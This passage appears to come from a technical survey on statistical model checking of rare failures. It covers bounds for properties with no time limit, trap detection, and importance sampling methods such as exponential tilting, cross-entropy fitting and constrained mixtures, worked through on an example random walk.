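An assumption about the tail can replace the maximum. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) includes a case in which the probability of large losses falls at least exponentially as the losses grow, and *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) covers heavier tails by assuming a limit on the average of some power of the loss. For example, if the mean squared loss is at most M, losses above a cut-off T contribute at most M/T to the expected loss. But simulation can't confirm the limit M, because a sufficiently rare loss can raise the mean squared loss without appearing in the sample.

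Even with a known maximum loss, the DKW bound on CVaR is loose when CVaR covers a very small share of outcomes. In the earlier example of an accident costing up to 1 billion dollars, suppose none of 3 million runs loses more than 1 million. The one-sided DKW bound on the mean loss in the worst one in a thousand outcomes is then about 707 million dollars. If the analyst chose the 1 million threshold beforehand, the rule of three bounds the probability of exceeding it at one in a million. At most a thousandth of the worst outcomes can then exceed the threshold, so the mean loss across all the worst outcomes is at most about 2 million dollars.

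## Properties with no time limit and runs that never end

A simulator can determine whether a pump breaks within three steps by running three steps. It is harder to determine whether the pump *ever* breaks, because a run of any length settles the question only if the pump breaks during it.

Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin of unknown bias. If someone tosses it forever, the probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads has any chance, and 0 otherwise. After a million tails in a row, the rule of three puts the chance of heads per toss below 3 in a million at 95% confidence. That range includes zero, so the probability of eventually seeing heads could still be 0 or 1. To bound the probability of such a property, the analyst needs information about the model that can't be learned from the runs.

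### Counting unfinished runs as failures

Suppose the simulator stops every run at step T. By then the run has failed, has reached a state from which failure is impossible, or is undecided. At worst, every undecided run would have failed later, so

p ≤ P(failed by T) + P(undecided at T).

If the analyst counts undecided runs as failures, the probability that a run counts as a failure is at least p, the true failure probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for that count is at least as large as this probability, so it is also an upper bound on p. For a lower bound, the analyst counts undecided runs as safe.

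As the number of runs grows, the upper bound converges to the right-hand side, so T must be large enough to leave very few runs undecided. In the example walk, the probability of being undecided is about 10^-3 after 50 steps, 2.1 × 10^-5 after 100 and 1.6 × 10^-8 after 200. Even with unlimited runs, a cut-off at 100 steps would give a bound more than 20 times the true p. A cut-off at 200 gives a bound less than 2% above p, and takes almost no extra computation because the average run lasts three steps.

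Counting undecided runs as safe makes an upper bound unsound. The walk needs at least 19 steps to climb from 1 to 20, so no run can fail if the cut-off is 18 steps. Thirty million runs would then appear to show that p is below 10^-7, about a tenth of its true value. Discarding the undecided runs leads to the same error.

The method is useless for a system that never reaches a permanently safe state, such as a server meant to run indefinitely. Every run that hasn't failed is undecided, so the upper bound is close to 1 for every T, even if the server can't fail.

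Programs raise the same difficulty, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. If the failure is that the program never halts, the share of runs still going at step T gives a sound upper bound without any knowledge of the program. But the bound can shrink slowly as T grows. For example, suppose a program starts a counter at 1 and moves it up or down on each toss of a fair coin until it reaches 0. It halts with probability 1, but its chance of still running after T steps is about √(2/(πT)). Reducing that chance to one in a million requires a cut-off of about 6 × 10^11 steps, and the average run up to that cut-off lasts 1.3 million steps.

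The analyst can prove a bound on how likely unfinished runs are to fail, instead of assuming that they all do. Suppose the counter instead moves up with probability 2/3, and reaching 0 is a failure. Half the runs then drift upwards forever. From height i, the probability of ever reaching 0 is 2^-i, by the same kind of calculation as for the example walk. The analyst can therefore stop any run that reaches height 20, count it as safe, and add 2^-20, or about one in a million, to the upper bound on the failure probability.

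### Finding the safe states beforehand

Younes, Clarke and Zuliani (2010), in *Statistical verification of probabilistic properties with unbounded until*, proposed two methods. One method first finds the states that can't lead to failure, and the simulator then stops any run that enters one of them. In a finite Markov chain, a run eventually fails or enters such a state with probability 1. Each run therefore ends with a 1 or 0, and the usual bounds apply.

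This analysis uses the model's possible transitions but not their probabilities. It suits large models whose possible transitions have a compact symbolic form. Otherwise it can take nearly as much computation as the exhaustive calculation that simulation was meant to avoid. In one test on a Bluetooth model with 569,000 states, the analysis took 281 of the method's 284 seconds, while PRISM's numerical method took 261 seconds in total.

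### Detecting that a run is trapped

With probability 1, a run of a finite chain eventually enters a set of states that it can't leave and keeps revisiting. If the run hasn't failed by then and this trapping set contains no failure state, the run will never fail. The simplest trapping set is a single state that leads only to itself, which a simulator can recognise at once. When estimating probabilities, Budde and colleagues assume that every trapping set is of this kind, which is true for most models in the standard collections.

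Larger traps are harder to recognise. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, detect them from the run itself, knowing only a lower limit p_min on the probability of every possible transition. The simulator records the transitions it has seen and looks for a set of states that the run is circling within and has not left. If this candidate set does have an exit, at least one of its states has a transition out of the set with probability p_min or more. Each visit to that state misses the exit with probability at most 1 − p_min. The chance that the run visits every state in the set k times without leaving is therefore at most

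(1 − p_min)^k.

With p_min = 0.01 and an allowed error of 0.001, k is 688. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states, because the argument needs only one state with an exit. Like a confidence level, the formula limits how often the check wrongly passes a set with an exit. It does not give the probability that a set is a trap once it has passed, although Daca and colleagues describe it that way in their first example.

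A run may circle within many sets of states before it reaches a real trap, and the check could mistake any of them for one. Let η be the allowed probability of wrongly stopping a run. Daca and colleagues use the union bound, allotting η/2 to the first candidate set, η/4 to the second and so on. They also count only visits made after the set has become the candidate. With η = 0.001 and p_min = 0.01, the first candidate needs 757 visits to each state and each later one needs about 69 more than the last, so the tenth needs 1,377.

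If the property is that the run eventually reaches a failure state, the simulator may stop a run that would have failed later, but it never records a failure that didn't happen. The probability of a recorded failure therefore lies between p − η and p, and the analyst must add η to the upper limit. If the target is one in a million, η must be much smaller than that. Because k grows only with the logarithm of 1/η, reducing η from 0.001 to 10^-7 raises the first candidate's requirement from 757 visits to only 1,673.

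A smaller p_min requires more computation, because k is roughly proportional to 1/p_min. At p_min = 10^-6 and η = 0.001, the first candidate needs 7.6 million visits to every state. The analyst can often read p_min from the model's description, but it may be tiny even when the individual probabilities are not. If forty copies of the example pump all move at once, the probability that they all go from working to worn in the same step is 0.1^40, or 10^-40. If only one randomly chosen pump moves per step, p_min is 0.0025.

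An assumed p_min that is too high invalidates the guarantee. If the analyst assumes 0.01 and the only exit has probability 0.0001, a run can visit the state with that exit 688 times and still have a 93% chance of never taking it. Rare transitions are also the ones an analyst is most likely to leave out of a model or overestimate, and a catastrophe may depend on one of them.

The method also needs more memory than ordinary simulation, because it must store the states of the candidate set and count the visits to each. The stored set can be as large as the whole state space, as Budde and colleagues note. Visiting every state of a large trap many times can also take very long, because some states may be hard to reach from the others.

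Daca and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives, mostly on models from the PRISM benchmark suite. They tested probabilities against thresholds, with error rates of 1%, η = 0.001 and an indifference region extending 0.01 on either side of each threshold. The table gives running times in seconds, and a dash means the method took more than 15 minutes.

| Model | States | Trap detection | Random stopping | Reachability analysis | PRISM, numerical |
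|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth device discovery | 569,000 | 3.8 | 50 | 284 | 261 |
| Fault-tolerant circuit | 29 million | 6.0 | 275 | 60 | – |
| Contract signing | 1.7 × 10^15 | 31 | – | – | – |
| File transfer | over 40 million | 89 | 16 | – | – |
| Artificial chain | 39 | – | – | 75 | 2.0 |

Trap detection worked well on huge models whose runs quickly reached small traps. It failed on the 39-state chain because the average run took more than 500,000 steps to reach the end, and the candidate set kept changing before then. Most of the tests in the table needed between 200 and 1,400 runs, far too few to estimate a probability of one in a million.

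The same idea covers any property in linear temporal logic, including ones about what happens infinitely often. For these properties, the simulator has to find the complete trapping set to classify a run, and it can err in either direction. In a queueing model with a trap of more than 500,000 states, testing whether runs reached their goal took 3.4 seconds, because they reached it before the simulator needed to explore the trap. Testing a more general property on the same model took over 15 minutes, compared with 221 seconds for PRISM's numerical method.

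All of this requires finitely many states. The runs of the upward-drifting counter that never return to 0 visit each height only finitely often and are never trapped, so the rule would almost never stop them.

### Stopping runs at random

The other method of Younes and colleagues stops the run at each step with a small probability s and weights the observed failures to make up for runs stopped early. A run that would fail at step t has a (1 − s)^t chance of reaching step t. If it does, it counts as 1/(1 − s)^t failures, so the average count per run is exactly p. With s = 0.01, a failure at step 60 counts as 1.83 failures.

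The method doesn't require any particular structure in the model, but its error is hard to control. If failures can happen arbitrarily late, the weights have no maximum, and samples of a quantity with no known maximum generally can't give a sound upper bound on its mean. Even the variance is finite only if the probability of failing at step t shrinks faster than (1 − s)^t. In a finite chain, this probability typically shrinks like λ^t, where λ is the size of the transition matrix's largest eigenvalue other than 1. So s must be less than 1 − λ, which is 0.069 for the example walk. Daca and colleagues point out that computing λ is as hard as the original problem, and that the method's guarantee holds only in the limit of many runs.

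Choosing s by trial and error can give wrong answers. On a 41-state version of the artificial chain, a stopping probability of s = 10^-3 per step led to the wrong verdict because runs needed about 2.2 million steps on average to finish. But a smaller s makes runs that have entered a trap continue longer, for an average of 100,000 steps at s = 10^-5.

An earlier method had more basic faults. In 2005, Sen and colleagues proposed a procedure that relied on testing whether the probability of ever reaching the target was zero. In *A bounded statistical approach for model checking of unbounded until properties*, He, Jennings and colleagues (2010) found that this test depends on a parameter that users are unlikely to set correctly, and that it is valid only for models without loops. A finite model without loops finishes within a fixed number of steps, so a method for properties with no time limit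 is hardly necessary there. Their own method converts the question into an equivalent one about a time-bounded property of a modified model. According to Daca and colleagues, this conversion requires knowing which transitions are possible.

### Long-run behaviour

Some questions are about systems that run forever, such as what share of the time a machine spends in a dangerous state. If the chain can get from every state to every other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period, the probability of being in each state settles to a long-run value that doesn't depend on the starting state. The mixing time is the number of steps after which these probabilities are within a chosen distance of their long-run values from every starting state. An analyst who knows the mixing time can bound the long-run share of time in dangerous states by simulating n independent runs of that length, recording whether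 each ends in a dangerous state, computing a Clopper–Pearson upper limit and adding the chosen distance.

Suppose a machine switches between a normal and a degraded mode with probability one in a million per step in either direction. In the long run it spends half its time in each mode. But if it starts in normal mode, it has only a 9% chance of being in degraded mode after 100,000 steps. This probability takes about 2 million steps to get within 0.01 of its long-run value, and 7.7 million to get within 10^-7, the accuracy needed to check a bound of one in a million. The results don't show when a simulation is too short, because they look steady even if the machine has never left normal mode.

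Mixing times are usually unknown. Kueffner and colleagues describe a learning method for Markov decision processes that relies on the mixing time, and note that the bound on it that can be calculated in advance grows exponentially with the size of the model. A related approach uses p_min and the number of states to calculate how long each run must be. With p_min = 0.01, a model with n states needs runs on the order of 100^n steps. Daca and colleagues left this approach out of their comparison because it timed out on even the smallest benchmarks.

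Perfect simulation doesn't require knowing the mixing time. In its best-known form, coupling from the past, a computer starts one copy of the chain in each state at some time before time 0 and drives all the copies with the same random numbers. If they have all merged by time 0, their common state is an exact draw from the long-run distribution, because any earlier start would have led to the same state. If they haven't, the computer starts further back and reuses the same random numbers for the steps it has already simulated. The analyst must be able to start the model in any state, and following a copy from every state is feasible only for small models or ones with helpful structure, such as an ordering of the states that the transitions preserve.

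### What samples alone can't establish

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that without a known lower limit on the transition probabilities, no amount of sampling guarantees that an algorithm will learn which actions make a property with no time limit most likely. Their proof uses two environments in which an agent waits in one state and repeatedly chooses between a red and a blue action. In the first environment, red leads to the goal with probability s, blue leads to a permanent dead end with probability s, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second, the colours are reversed. An agent that always chooses the right colour reaches the goal with probability 1, and one that always chooses the wrong colour never reaches it.

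Until the agent leaves the waiting state, the data are the same in both environments, so any algorithm has at least a one-half chance of getting one of them wrong. The probability of N samples without an exit is (1 − s)^N. To keep the error probability at δ or below, the algorithm therefore needs ½(1 − s)^N ≤ δ, or

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − s).

At δ = 0.05, this is 2.3 million samples if s is one in a million and 2.3 billion if s is one in a billion. Since s is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no finite N is enough for every environment. The result holds even if the algorithm may sample any transition directly. Yang and colleagues extend it to every property in linear temporal logic except those that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. They show that algorithms can learn these exceptions with a guarantee. In their experiments with existing learning algorithms, the number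 of samples needed for a 90% chance of success rose steeply as s fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

Knowing p_min, or a limit on how long the system takes to settle, removes the difficulty by ruling out very small values of s. An algorithm can also report the best interval it has found without guaranteeing its width, as the 2019 method of Ashok and colleagues does, but that interval may run from 0 to 1.

The analyst can instead add a time limit to the property. This is often better for safety decisions anyway, because a machine with any constant failure rate, however small, will eventually fail with probability 1. If the rate is 10^-9 per hour, the probability of failing within 10,000 hours is about one in 100,000. With this time limit, every run has a definite result, and the analyst can bound the failure probability without knowing p_min, the mixing time or which transitions are possible.

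## Importance sampling for rare failures

Crude simulation needs about 100 million runs to measure a probability of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10%, because almost every run ends safely. Importance sampling simulates an altered model in which failures are common, then weights each failing run to correct for the alteration. On the example walk, 100 runs are enough for the same precision. A badly chosen alteration can do worse than crude simulation. Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012), in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, trace importance sampling to the Manhattan Project in the 1940s.

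### The weighted estimate

Let P(run) be the probability of a run under the original model and Q(run) its probability under the altered one. The weight of the run is its likelihood ratio, w = P(run)/Q(run). In a Markov chain, w is a product with one factor per step, the original transition probability divided by the altered one, so the simulator can update it as the run proceeds. After n runs of the altered model, the estimate of p is

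(1/n) × (the sum of w over the runs that failed).

The average contribution of one run is the sum, over all possible failing runs, of each run's weight times its probability under the altered model. Each term is Q(run) × P(run)/Q(run) = P(run), so the sum is p. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is p.

The cancellation works only if Q(run) is positive for every failing run that the original model can produce. The altered model may leave out safe runs because they contribute nothing to the estimate. Suppose the altered version of the example walk always moves up. Every run then climbs from 1 to 20 in 19 steps and has weight (1/3)^19, or 8.6 × 10^-10. Because every run fails with the same weight, the estimate looks precise, but it is 1,100 times too low because it omits every failing run that takes a step down.

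The variance of one run's contribution is

(the sum of P(run)²/Q(run) over all failing runs) − p².

A good alteration keeps this sum small by not making any failing run much less likely, relative to the other failing runs, than it was in the original model.

### The ideal alteration

The variance is zero if the altered model is the original one conditioned on failure, so that Q(run) = P(run)/p for failing runs and 0 for all others. Every run then fails and has weight exactly p, so a single run gives the answer. But as Rubino and Tuffin point out, constructing this model requires knowing p, the probability the analyst wants to find.

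For a Markov chain, the conditioned model is another Markov chain. If h(i) is the failure probability from state i, the ideal probability of moving from i to j is the original probability multiplied by h(j)/h(i). In the example walk, h(i) is proportional to 2^i − 1, so the ideal chance of an upward step is

(1/3) × (2^(i+1) − 1)/(2^i − 1).

The ideal walk's probability of stepping up is 1 at position 1, where a step down would end the run safely. It is 7/9 at position 2 and 5/7 at position 3, and it approaches 2/3 at higher positions. The ideal walk therefore approximately swaps the original probabilities of stepping up and down when it is far from 0.

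In practice the analyst uses an approximation of h. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues report in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* that a good approximation can greatly improve accuracy, but the weights can still behave badly if the approximation is poor in a small part of the state space.

### Exponential tilting

Exponential tilting is a simpler way to choose the alteration. It multiplies the probability of each step x by e^(θx), then divides by M(θ), the average of e^(θx) under the original model, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A run of T steps with total displacement S then has weight M(θ)^T e^(−θS).

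The weight does not depend on the length of the run if M(θ) = 1. For the example walk, writing y for e^θ, this condition is

y/3 + 2/(3y) = 1, or y² − 3y + 2 = 0.

The solution y = 1 leaves the walk unchanged. The other solution, y = 2, doubles the chance of an upward step to 2/3 and halves the chance of a downward step to 1/3. Each upward step then multiplies the weight by 1/2, and each downward step multiplies it by 2. A failing run has 19 more upward steps than downward ones, so its weight is 2^-19 regardless of its length.

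The swapped walk fails with probability q = 0.5/(1 − 2^-20), very close to one half, and 2^-19 × q is exactly 1/(2^20 − 1), the known value of p. With 100 runs, the relative standard error is √((1 − q)/(100q)), or 10%. The swapped runs average 27 steps instead of three, but the total number of simulated steps still falls by a factor of more than 100,000.

Because every failing run has the same weight, the only unknown is q, an ordinary probability. The analyst can compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for q and multiply both ends by 2^-19 to get a sound interval for p. If 50 of 100 runs fail, the 95% interval for p is 7.6 × 10^-7 to 1.15 × 10^-6. With 5,000 runs, the analyst has a 96% chance of showing at 95% confidence that p is below one in a million. Crude simulation would need about 5 billion runs for a similar chance, because the true p is only 5% below that target.

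Other alterations of the walk do less well:

| Chance of an upward step | Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (original) | 0.0001% | 105 million |
| 0.5 | 5% | 10,800 |
| 0.6 | 33% | 425 |
| 2/3 (swapped) | 50% | 100 |
| 0.7 | 57% | 133 |
| 0.75 | 67% | infinite variance |

In the last row, failures are more common than in the swapped walk, but each pair of one upward and one downward step multiplies the weight by (1/3 × 2/3)/(3/4 × 1/4) = 32/27. Long runs can therefore have very large weights. Although these runs are rare, they make the average squared weight infinite once the chance of an upward step exceeds about 0.739.

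When the weights vary, p is the mean of a quantity that can take many values, so the difficulty with unbounded losses applies here too. A sound upper bound on p needs a known maximum weight b, and a bound that relies only on b will usually be no lower than about 3b/n at 95% confidence. With an upward chance of 0.5, each step down and back up reduces the weight, so the direct climb has the largest weight, 4.5 × 10^-4. The weights have no maximum if the upward chance is above 2/3.

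Tilting also works for continuous inputs. For a normal distribution, it moves the mean and leaves the variance unchanged. A standard normal variable exceeds 4 with probability 3.2 × 10^-5, and crude simulation needs about 3.2 million draws to estimate this probability with a 10% relative standard error. Moving the mean to 4.23 reduces the number of draws to about 450. With several inputs, the usual method is to move the mean to the most likely point at which the system fails. Systems with several separate ways of failing traditionally require a mixture of such shifts, as Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*.

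### How an alteration can backfire

Rubino and Tuffin illustrate the danger with a single component whose lifetime is exponentially distributed with rate 0.1. It fails before time 1 with probability 9.5%. Simulating with a rate of 1.6 makes the variance about 19 times smaller than in crude simulation. A rate of 6 gives almost no improvement over crude simulation, and a rate of 7 doubles its variance, because most simulated failures then happen very early and the few late ones have large weights.

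The variance can become infinite when the rare event is a long duration. Suppose outages last an exponentially distributed time with rate λ, the failure is an outage of at least T, and the simulator uses rate r instead. An outage of length y has weight (λ/r) e^((r−λ)y), and the average squared contribution is

(λ²/r) × (the integral of e^(−(2λ−r)y) from T to infinity) = λ² e^(−(2λ−r)T) / (r(2λ − r)).

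The formula holds only for r below 2λ, because the integral is infinite at 2λ or more. If the mean outage is one hour, simulating outages with a mean of half an hour or less therefore gives an estimate with infinite variance, although crude simulation gives one with finite variance. This change makes long outages rarer, when the aim is to make them more common. The variance can also become infinite when the alteration makes failures more common, as in the walk with an upward chance of 0.75.

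### Bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency

Two standard criteria describe how an importance sampling method performs as failures become rarer. Let Z be the contribution of one run, which is w if the run fails and 0 otherwise.

A method has *bounded relative error* if the standard deviation of Z divided by p stays below some constant as p approaches 0. The number of runs needed for a given relative precision then has a fixed limit, however rare the failure is.

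A method has *logarithmic efficiency* if

ln(mean of Z²) / ln p approaches 2 as p approaches 0.

The ratio can't exceed 2, because the mean of Z² is at least p². For crude simulation it is always 1. With logarithmic efficiency, the number of runs needed can still grow without limit as p approaches 0, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of 1/p.

The outage example shows that an estimator can be logarithmically efficient without having bounded relative error. With a mean outage of one hour, an outage lasts at least T hours with probability p = e^-T. If outages are instead simulated with a mean of T hours, which is close to the best choice, the mean of Z² is about eT/2 times p². A 10% standard error then takes about 1,900 runs for T = 14, where p is 8.3 × 10^-7, and about 4,000 for T = 30, where p is 9.4 × 10^-14. The number of runs grows without bound as p shrinks, so the relative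 error is not bounded, but it grows only in proportion to ln(1/p), which is slow enough for logarithmic efficiency.

The swapped walk meets the stronger criterion. If the barrier is at height b instead of 20, the relative variance of one run is 1 − 2^(1−b), which is always below 1. With a barrier at 1,000, p is about 10^-301, and 100 runs still give a standard error of 10% of p. The swap therefore has bounded relative error, although Rubino and Tuffin say in their 2009 tutorial that it does not. In *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques* (2012), Tuffin and Ridder also prove the property for a fixed barrier as the chance of an upward step approaches 0.

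Neither criterion includes the computation per run, which for the swapped walk grows in proportion to the height of the barrier. L'Ecuyer and colleagues add that bounded relative error does not ensure a reliable estimate of the variance. A reliable estimate requires control of higher moments, typically the fourth. The relative variance is often harder to estimate than p.

### The number of runs an alteration needs

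The variance can also exaggerate the number of runs needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, base their answer on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the conditioned model and the altered one. It is

D = the average of ln(w/p) over failing runs,

where the average uses the failing runs' probabilities in the conditioned model. D is zero if the altered model is the ideal one, and it grows as the two models move apart. Roughly e^D runs are both necessary and sufficient, provided that ln(w/p) is usually close to its average.

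The theorem has two halves. With e^(D+t) runs, the average relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 √(the chance that ln(w/p) exceeds D + t/2).

With only e^(D−t) runs, the chance that the estimate reaches even half of p is at most

e^(−t/2) + 2 × (the chance that ln(w/p) is at most D − t/2).

Both chances again refer to the conditioned model. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make the error bounds tight. For the swapped walk, the first bound guarantees an average error of 10% only with 20,000 runs, although the standard error is already 10% with 100 runs.

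For crude simulation every weight is 1, so D is ln(1/p) and e^D is 1/p, about a million for the example walk. An upward chance of 0.5 reduces e^D to 72, and the swap reduces it to 2. At an upward chance of 0.75, where the variance is infinite, e^D is only 3.2. The runs that cause the infinite variance wander for so long that a simulation of moderate size will rarely contain one, and they contribute little to p. The estimate is therefore usually close to p, but it has no finite standard error from which to calculate an interval.

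Bai and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about systems with several ways of failing. They propose judging a method directly by the chance that its estimate is close to p after a moderate number of runs. They present this as a complement to variance-based criteria and warn that it carries a risk of underestimation.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) have since found the exact condition for the estimate to converge, in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. In a sequence of problems where the failure becomes rarer and the number of runs n may change, the ratio of the estimate to p converges to 1 if and only if w/(np) converges to 0 for failing runs drawn from the conditioned model. In other words, no single typical failing run may account for a noticeable share of the estimate.

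They also prove that the altered model must fail with probability at least e^-D. For the swapped walk, this minimum is one half, and the walk fails with exactly that probability. The converse is false, because an altered model can produce a growing number of failures without its estimate converging.

### The cross-entropy method

An analyst who can't derive a good alteration can fit one to simulated failures. The cross-entropy method starts with a family of altered models that have adjustable parameters, and looks for the member with the smallest divergence D from the conditioned model. Since D equals a constant minus the average of ln Q(run) over the conditioned model's runs, minimising it means making the failing runs as probable as possible. The method estimates that average from weighted simulations:

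1. Simulate a batch of runs with the current altered model.
2. Give each failing run its weight w, and ignore the others.
3. Choose the parameters that maximise the sum of w ln Q(run), a weighted version of ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting.
4. Repeat from step 1 until the parameters settle, then estimate p from a new, usually larger, batch.

If the only parameter of the example walk is the chance of an upward step, step 3 sets it to the weighted number of upward steps in failing runs divided by the weighted number of all steps in those runs. Failing runs average 51 steps, 35 of them upward, so with large batches the method settles at 35/51, or 0.686, slightly above the swap's 2/3. Sampling with this value takes 101 runs to reach a 10% standard error, compared with 100 for the swap.

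The procedure can't start if no run in the first batch fails, and 1,000 runs of the original walk have only a 0.1% chance of containing a failure. The analyst therefore starts with a lower threshold, here height 6. About 16 of the 1,000 runs reach it, taking an average of 9.6 steps, 7.3 of them upward. Fitting to these runs gives an upward chance of 0.76. In the next batch, about 69% of runs reach the failure height of 20, and refitting to those runs brings the upward chance back towards 0.686. Stopping as soon as failures become common would be a mistake, because the final estimate would have infinite variance with an upward chance of 0.76. For harder problems, the analyst raises the threshold several times, each time to a level that a fixed share of the current batch exceeds.

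*Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) applies the method to power grids. The parameters are the probability of each possible contingency and a rate for an associated random time. The rare event occurs when a simulated measure of stress on a line exceeds a threshold.

The fitted parameters are random, so the quality of the final estimate varies between fits. Tuffin and Ridder estimated the probability that an exponential variable with mean 1 falls below 0.01, which is about 0.00995. They fitted the altered rate to 1,000 draws, of which only about ten are failures on average, and repeated the procedure 100 times. The worst fit, a rate of 492, gave more than eight times the variance of the best, a rate of 158, but still only about 1/22 the variance of crude simulation. Because a poor fit is always possible, they propose requiring only that the relative error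 stay bounded with a chosen probability.

### Fitting models written as commands

For a Markov chain, the most flexible family makes every transition probability a parameter. The fitted probability of each transition is then its weighted share of all transitions from the same state in failing runs, and with enough simulation the fit converges to the ideal model. A large model has too many transitions for this approach.

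Jégourel and colleagues use the model's own description to reduce the number of parameters. Many model checkers describe a system as a list of guarded commands, each of which has a condition, a change of state and a rate that can depend on the state. One command might be "if a pump of this type is working, it breaks at this rate". They multiply the rate of each command k by a positive parameter λ_k, so the next command is k with probability

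λ_k K_k / (λ_1 K_1 + λ_2 K_2 + …),

where K_k is the command's rate in the present state, or 0 if its condition is false. Positive parameters can't make a possible run impossible, so the estimate stays unbiased.

The best λ_k appears on both sides of the equation that defines it, so they substitute the previous values on one side. The update is equivalent to

new λ_k = old λ_k × (weighted number of times k occurred in failing runs) / (weighted number expected from the old parameters in the states those runs visited).

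If repairs are less common in failing runs than expected under the current parameters, the update makes them less likely in the next batch. A command absent from all the failing runs would get a parameter of zero and could never occur in later batches, so Jégourel and colleagues halve its parameter instead. They prove that the fitting problem has a single optimum, up to multiplying all the parameters by the same constant. They also prove that if the updates converge, they converge to this optimum, but they do not prove that the updates converge.

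They tested the method on two models. In the first, molecules A and B combine into C, which decays into D and then into E, starting with 1,000 each of A and B. They put the state space at about 10^15, which counts every combination of the five quantities, but conservation of molecules leaves only about 1.7 × 10^8 reachable states. One of the rare events was the number of D molecules reaching 470. To find starting parameters, they tried random ones in batches of 1,000 runs, and needed at most ten batches to find a run with the event. After 20 updates with 1,000 runs each, the variance was about 10^7 times smaller than that of crude simulation. The number of runs containing the event sometimes fell as the fit improved, because the method fits the parameters to the model conditioned on the event rather than maximising failures.

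The second model has six types of component, with three to seven components of each type, and fails when all components of any one type are down at once. It has 40,320 states, few enough for PRISM to compute the true probability. With 12 parameters and 10,000 runs per update, the average estimate was 1.7% below the true value, and the variance was more than 10^5 times smaller than that of crude simulation. The repair commands of four component types stopped appearing in the failing runs, and the parameters of those commands then halved at every update.

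Both reductions rely on the variance of the simulated weights. Jégourel and colleagues warn that this variance can be a very poor estimate of the true variance, for reasons that also affect confidence intervals. The comparison with PRISM is stronger evidence, but it only works for models small enough not to need simulation.

### Fits that are too narrow

The cross-entropy method minimises D, which can produce a model that gives the estimate infinite variance. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4. When the altered distribution is also normal and the method sets both its mean and its variance, the resulting variance is 0.0466, because nearly all values above 4 are only slightly above it. For an altered distribution with variance s²,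 the ratio P²/Q behaves like e^(−x² + x²/(2s²)) for large x, so the estimate has infinite variance whenever s² is below 1/2.

Beh and colleagues studied how the same fit behaves as the threshold rises. The divergence D stays bounded, with e^D approaching about 1.5, so the estimate converges however slowly the number of runs grows. But the importance weights have very few finite moments. They conjecture that crude simulation may converge faster once there are enough runs for it to converge at all.

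Lorek and colleagues prevent the infinite variance by restricting the fit. Their altered model is a mixture of normal distributions, and they prove that the variance is finite if every component's covariance matrix exceeds half of the original model's. The procedure first moves the mixture towards the failures through a series of intermediate thresholds, without weights, and then refits it with weights under the restriction.

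The tests covered seven problems with probabilities from about 5 × 10^-6 to 4 × 10^-3, with 20 repetitions of each test and 100,000 runs per estimate. On five of the problems, the unrestricted mixture gave a zero or unusable result in 99 of 100 repetitions, while the restricted mixture gave a usable result every time.

An older safeguard is the defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of runs from the original model. If that share is 10%, Q(run) is at least 0.1 × P(run), so no weight can exceed 10. On a problem with a failure probability of 4.8 × 10^-6, this method had a relative standard error of 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for the restricted mixture. Its maximum weight is also too large to give a useful sound bound, because a bound based only on that maximum would usually be no lower than 30/n, ten times the rule-of-three bound from crude simulation.

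Lorek and colleagues stress that a finite variance can still be very large, and their theorem covers only models with normally distributed inputs. One of the test problems is to estimate how often an image-recognition network's error exceeds a limit when 62 random disturbances are added to its parameters. The restricted method's estimates had a relative standard error of 0.7%, but differed by about 5% from the result of 50 million crude runs. The crude result has a standard error of about 2%, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

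### Neural networks as altered models

Lorek and colleagues can represent more complicated alterations by adding a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms one probability distribution into another whose density can still be computed. Adding the flow often reduced the variance further, but their guarantee of finite variance no longer applies.

Kim and Cai (2026), in *Accelerated Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation via Neural Network–Driven Importance Sampling*, train a network to approximate h, the probability of reaching the rare outcome from each state. Since h(i) equals the average of h(j) over the next states j, they train the network to satisfy this equation in the states that its own simulations visit. The network learns the logarithm of h because h can be extremely small. Training starts at a high temperature, where the rare outcome is more common, and they lower the temperature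 in stages.

One test of the method used a particle that moves on a two-dimensional grid and rarely crosses from one energy basin to another. The grid is small enough for an exact calculation, which gives a crossing probability of 2.1899 × 10^-13 per attempt. A briefly trained network gave 2.1921 × 10^-13, and one trained for longer gave 2.1937 × 10^-13. Both results agree with the exact value within their stated margins of error. Each network's result is the average of 100 estimates based on 100 successful crossings.

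The estimate is unbiased even if the network is inaccurate, because the weights correct for the network's errors. But even small errors in h can sharply increase the variance. Kim and Cai limit this increase by copying runs whose weights become large and randomly ending runs whose weights become small.

*When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) uses a network for rare events in systems that run indefinitely. The likelihood ratio of a whole run is a product that gains a factor with every step, so the network instead learns the ratio between each state's long-run probabilities in the original and altered models. Errors in this network matter more because the learned ratio is itself the weight, and no later step corrects the resulting bias.

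## Multilevel splitting and subset simulation

Importance sampling makes failures common by changing the model's probabilities. Splitting keeps those probabilities unchanged and copies the runs that come closest to failure, so more of the computation goes into runs that may still fail. On the example walk, splitting needs about 600 times fewer simulated steps than crude simulation, but about 200 times more than the best importance sampling.

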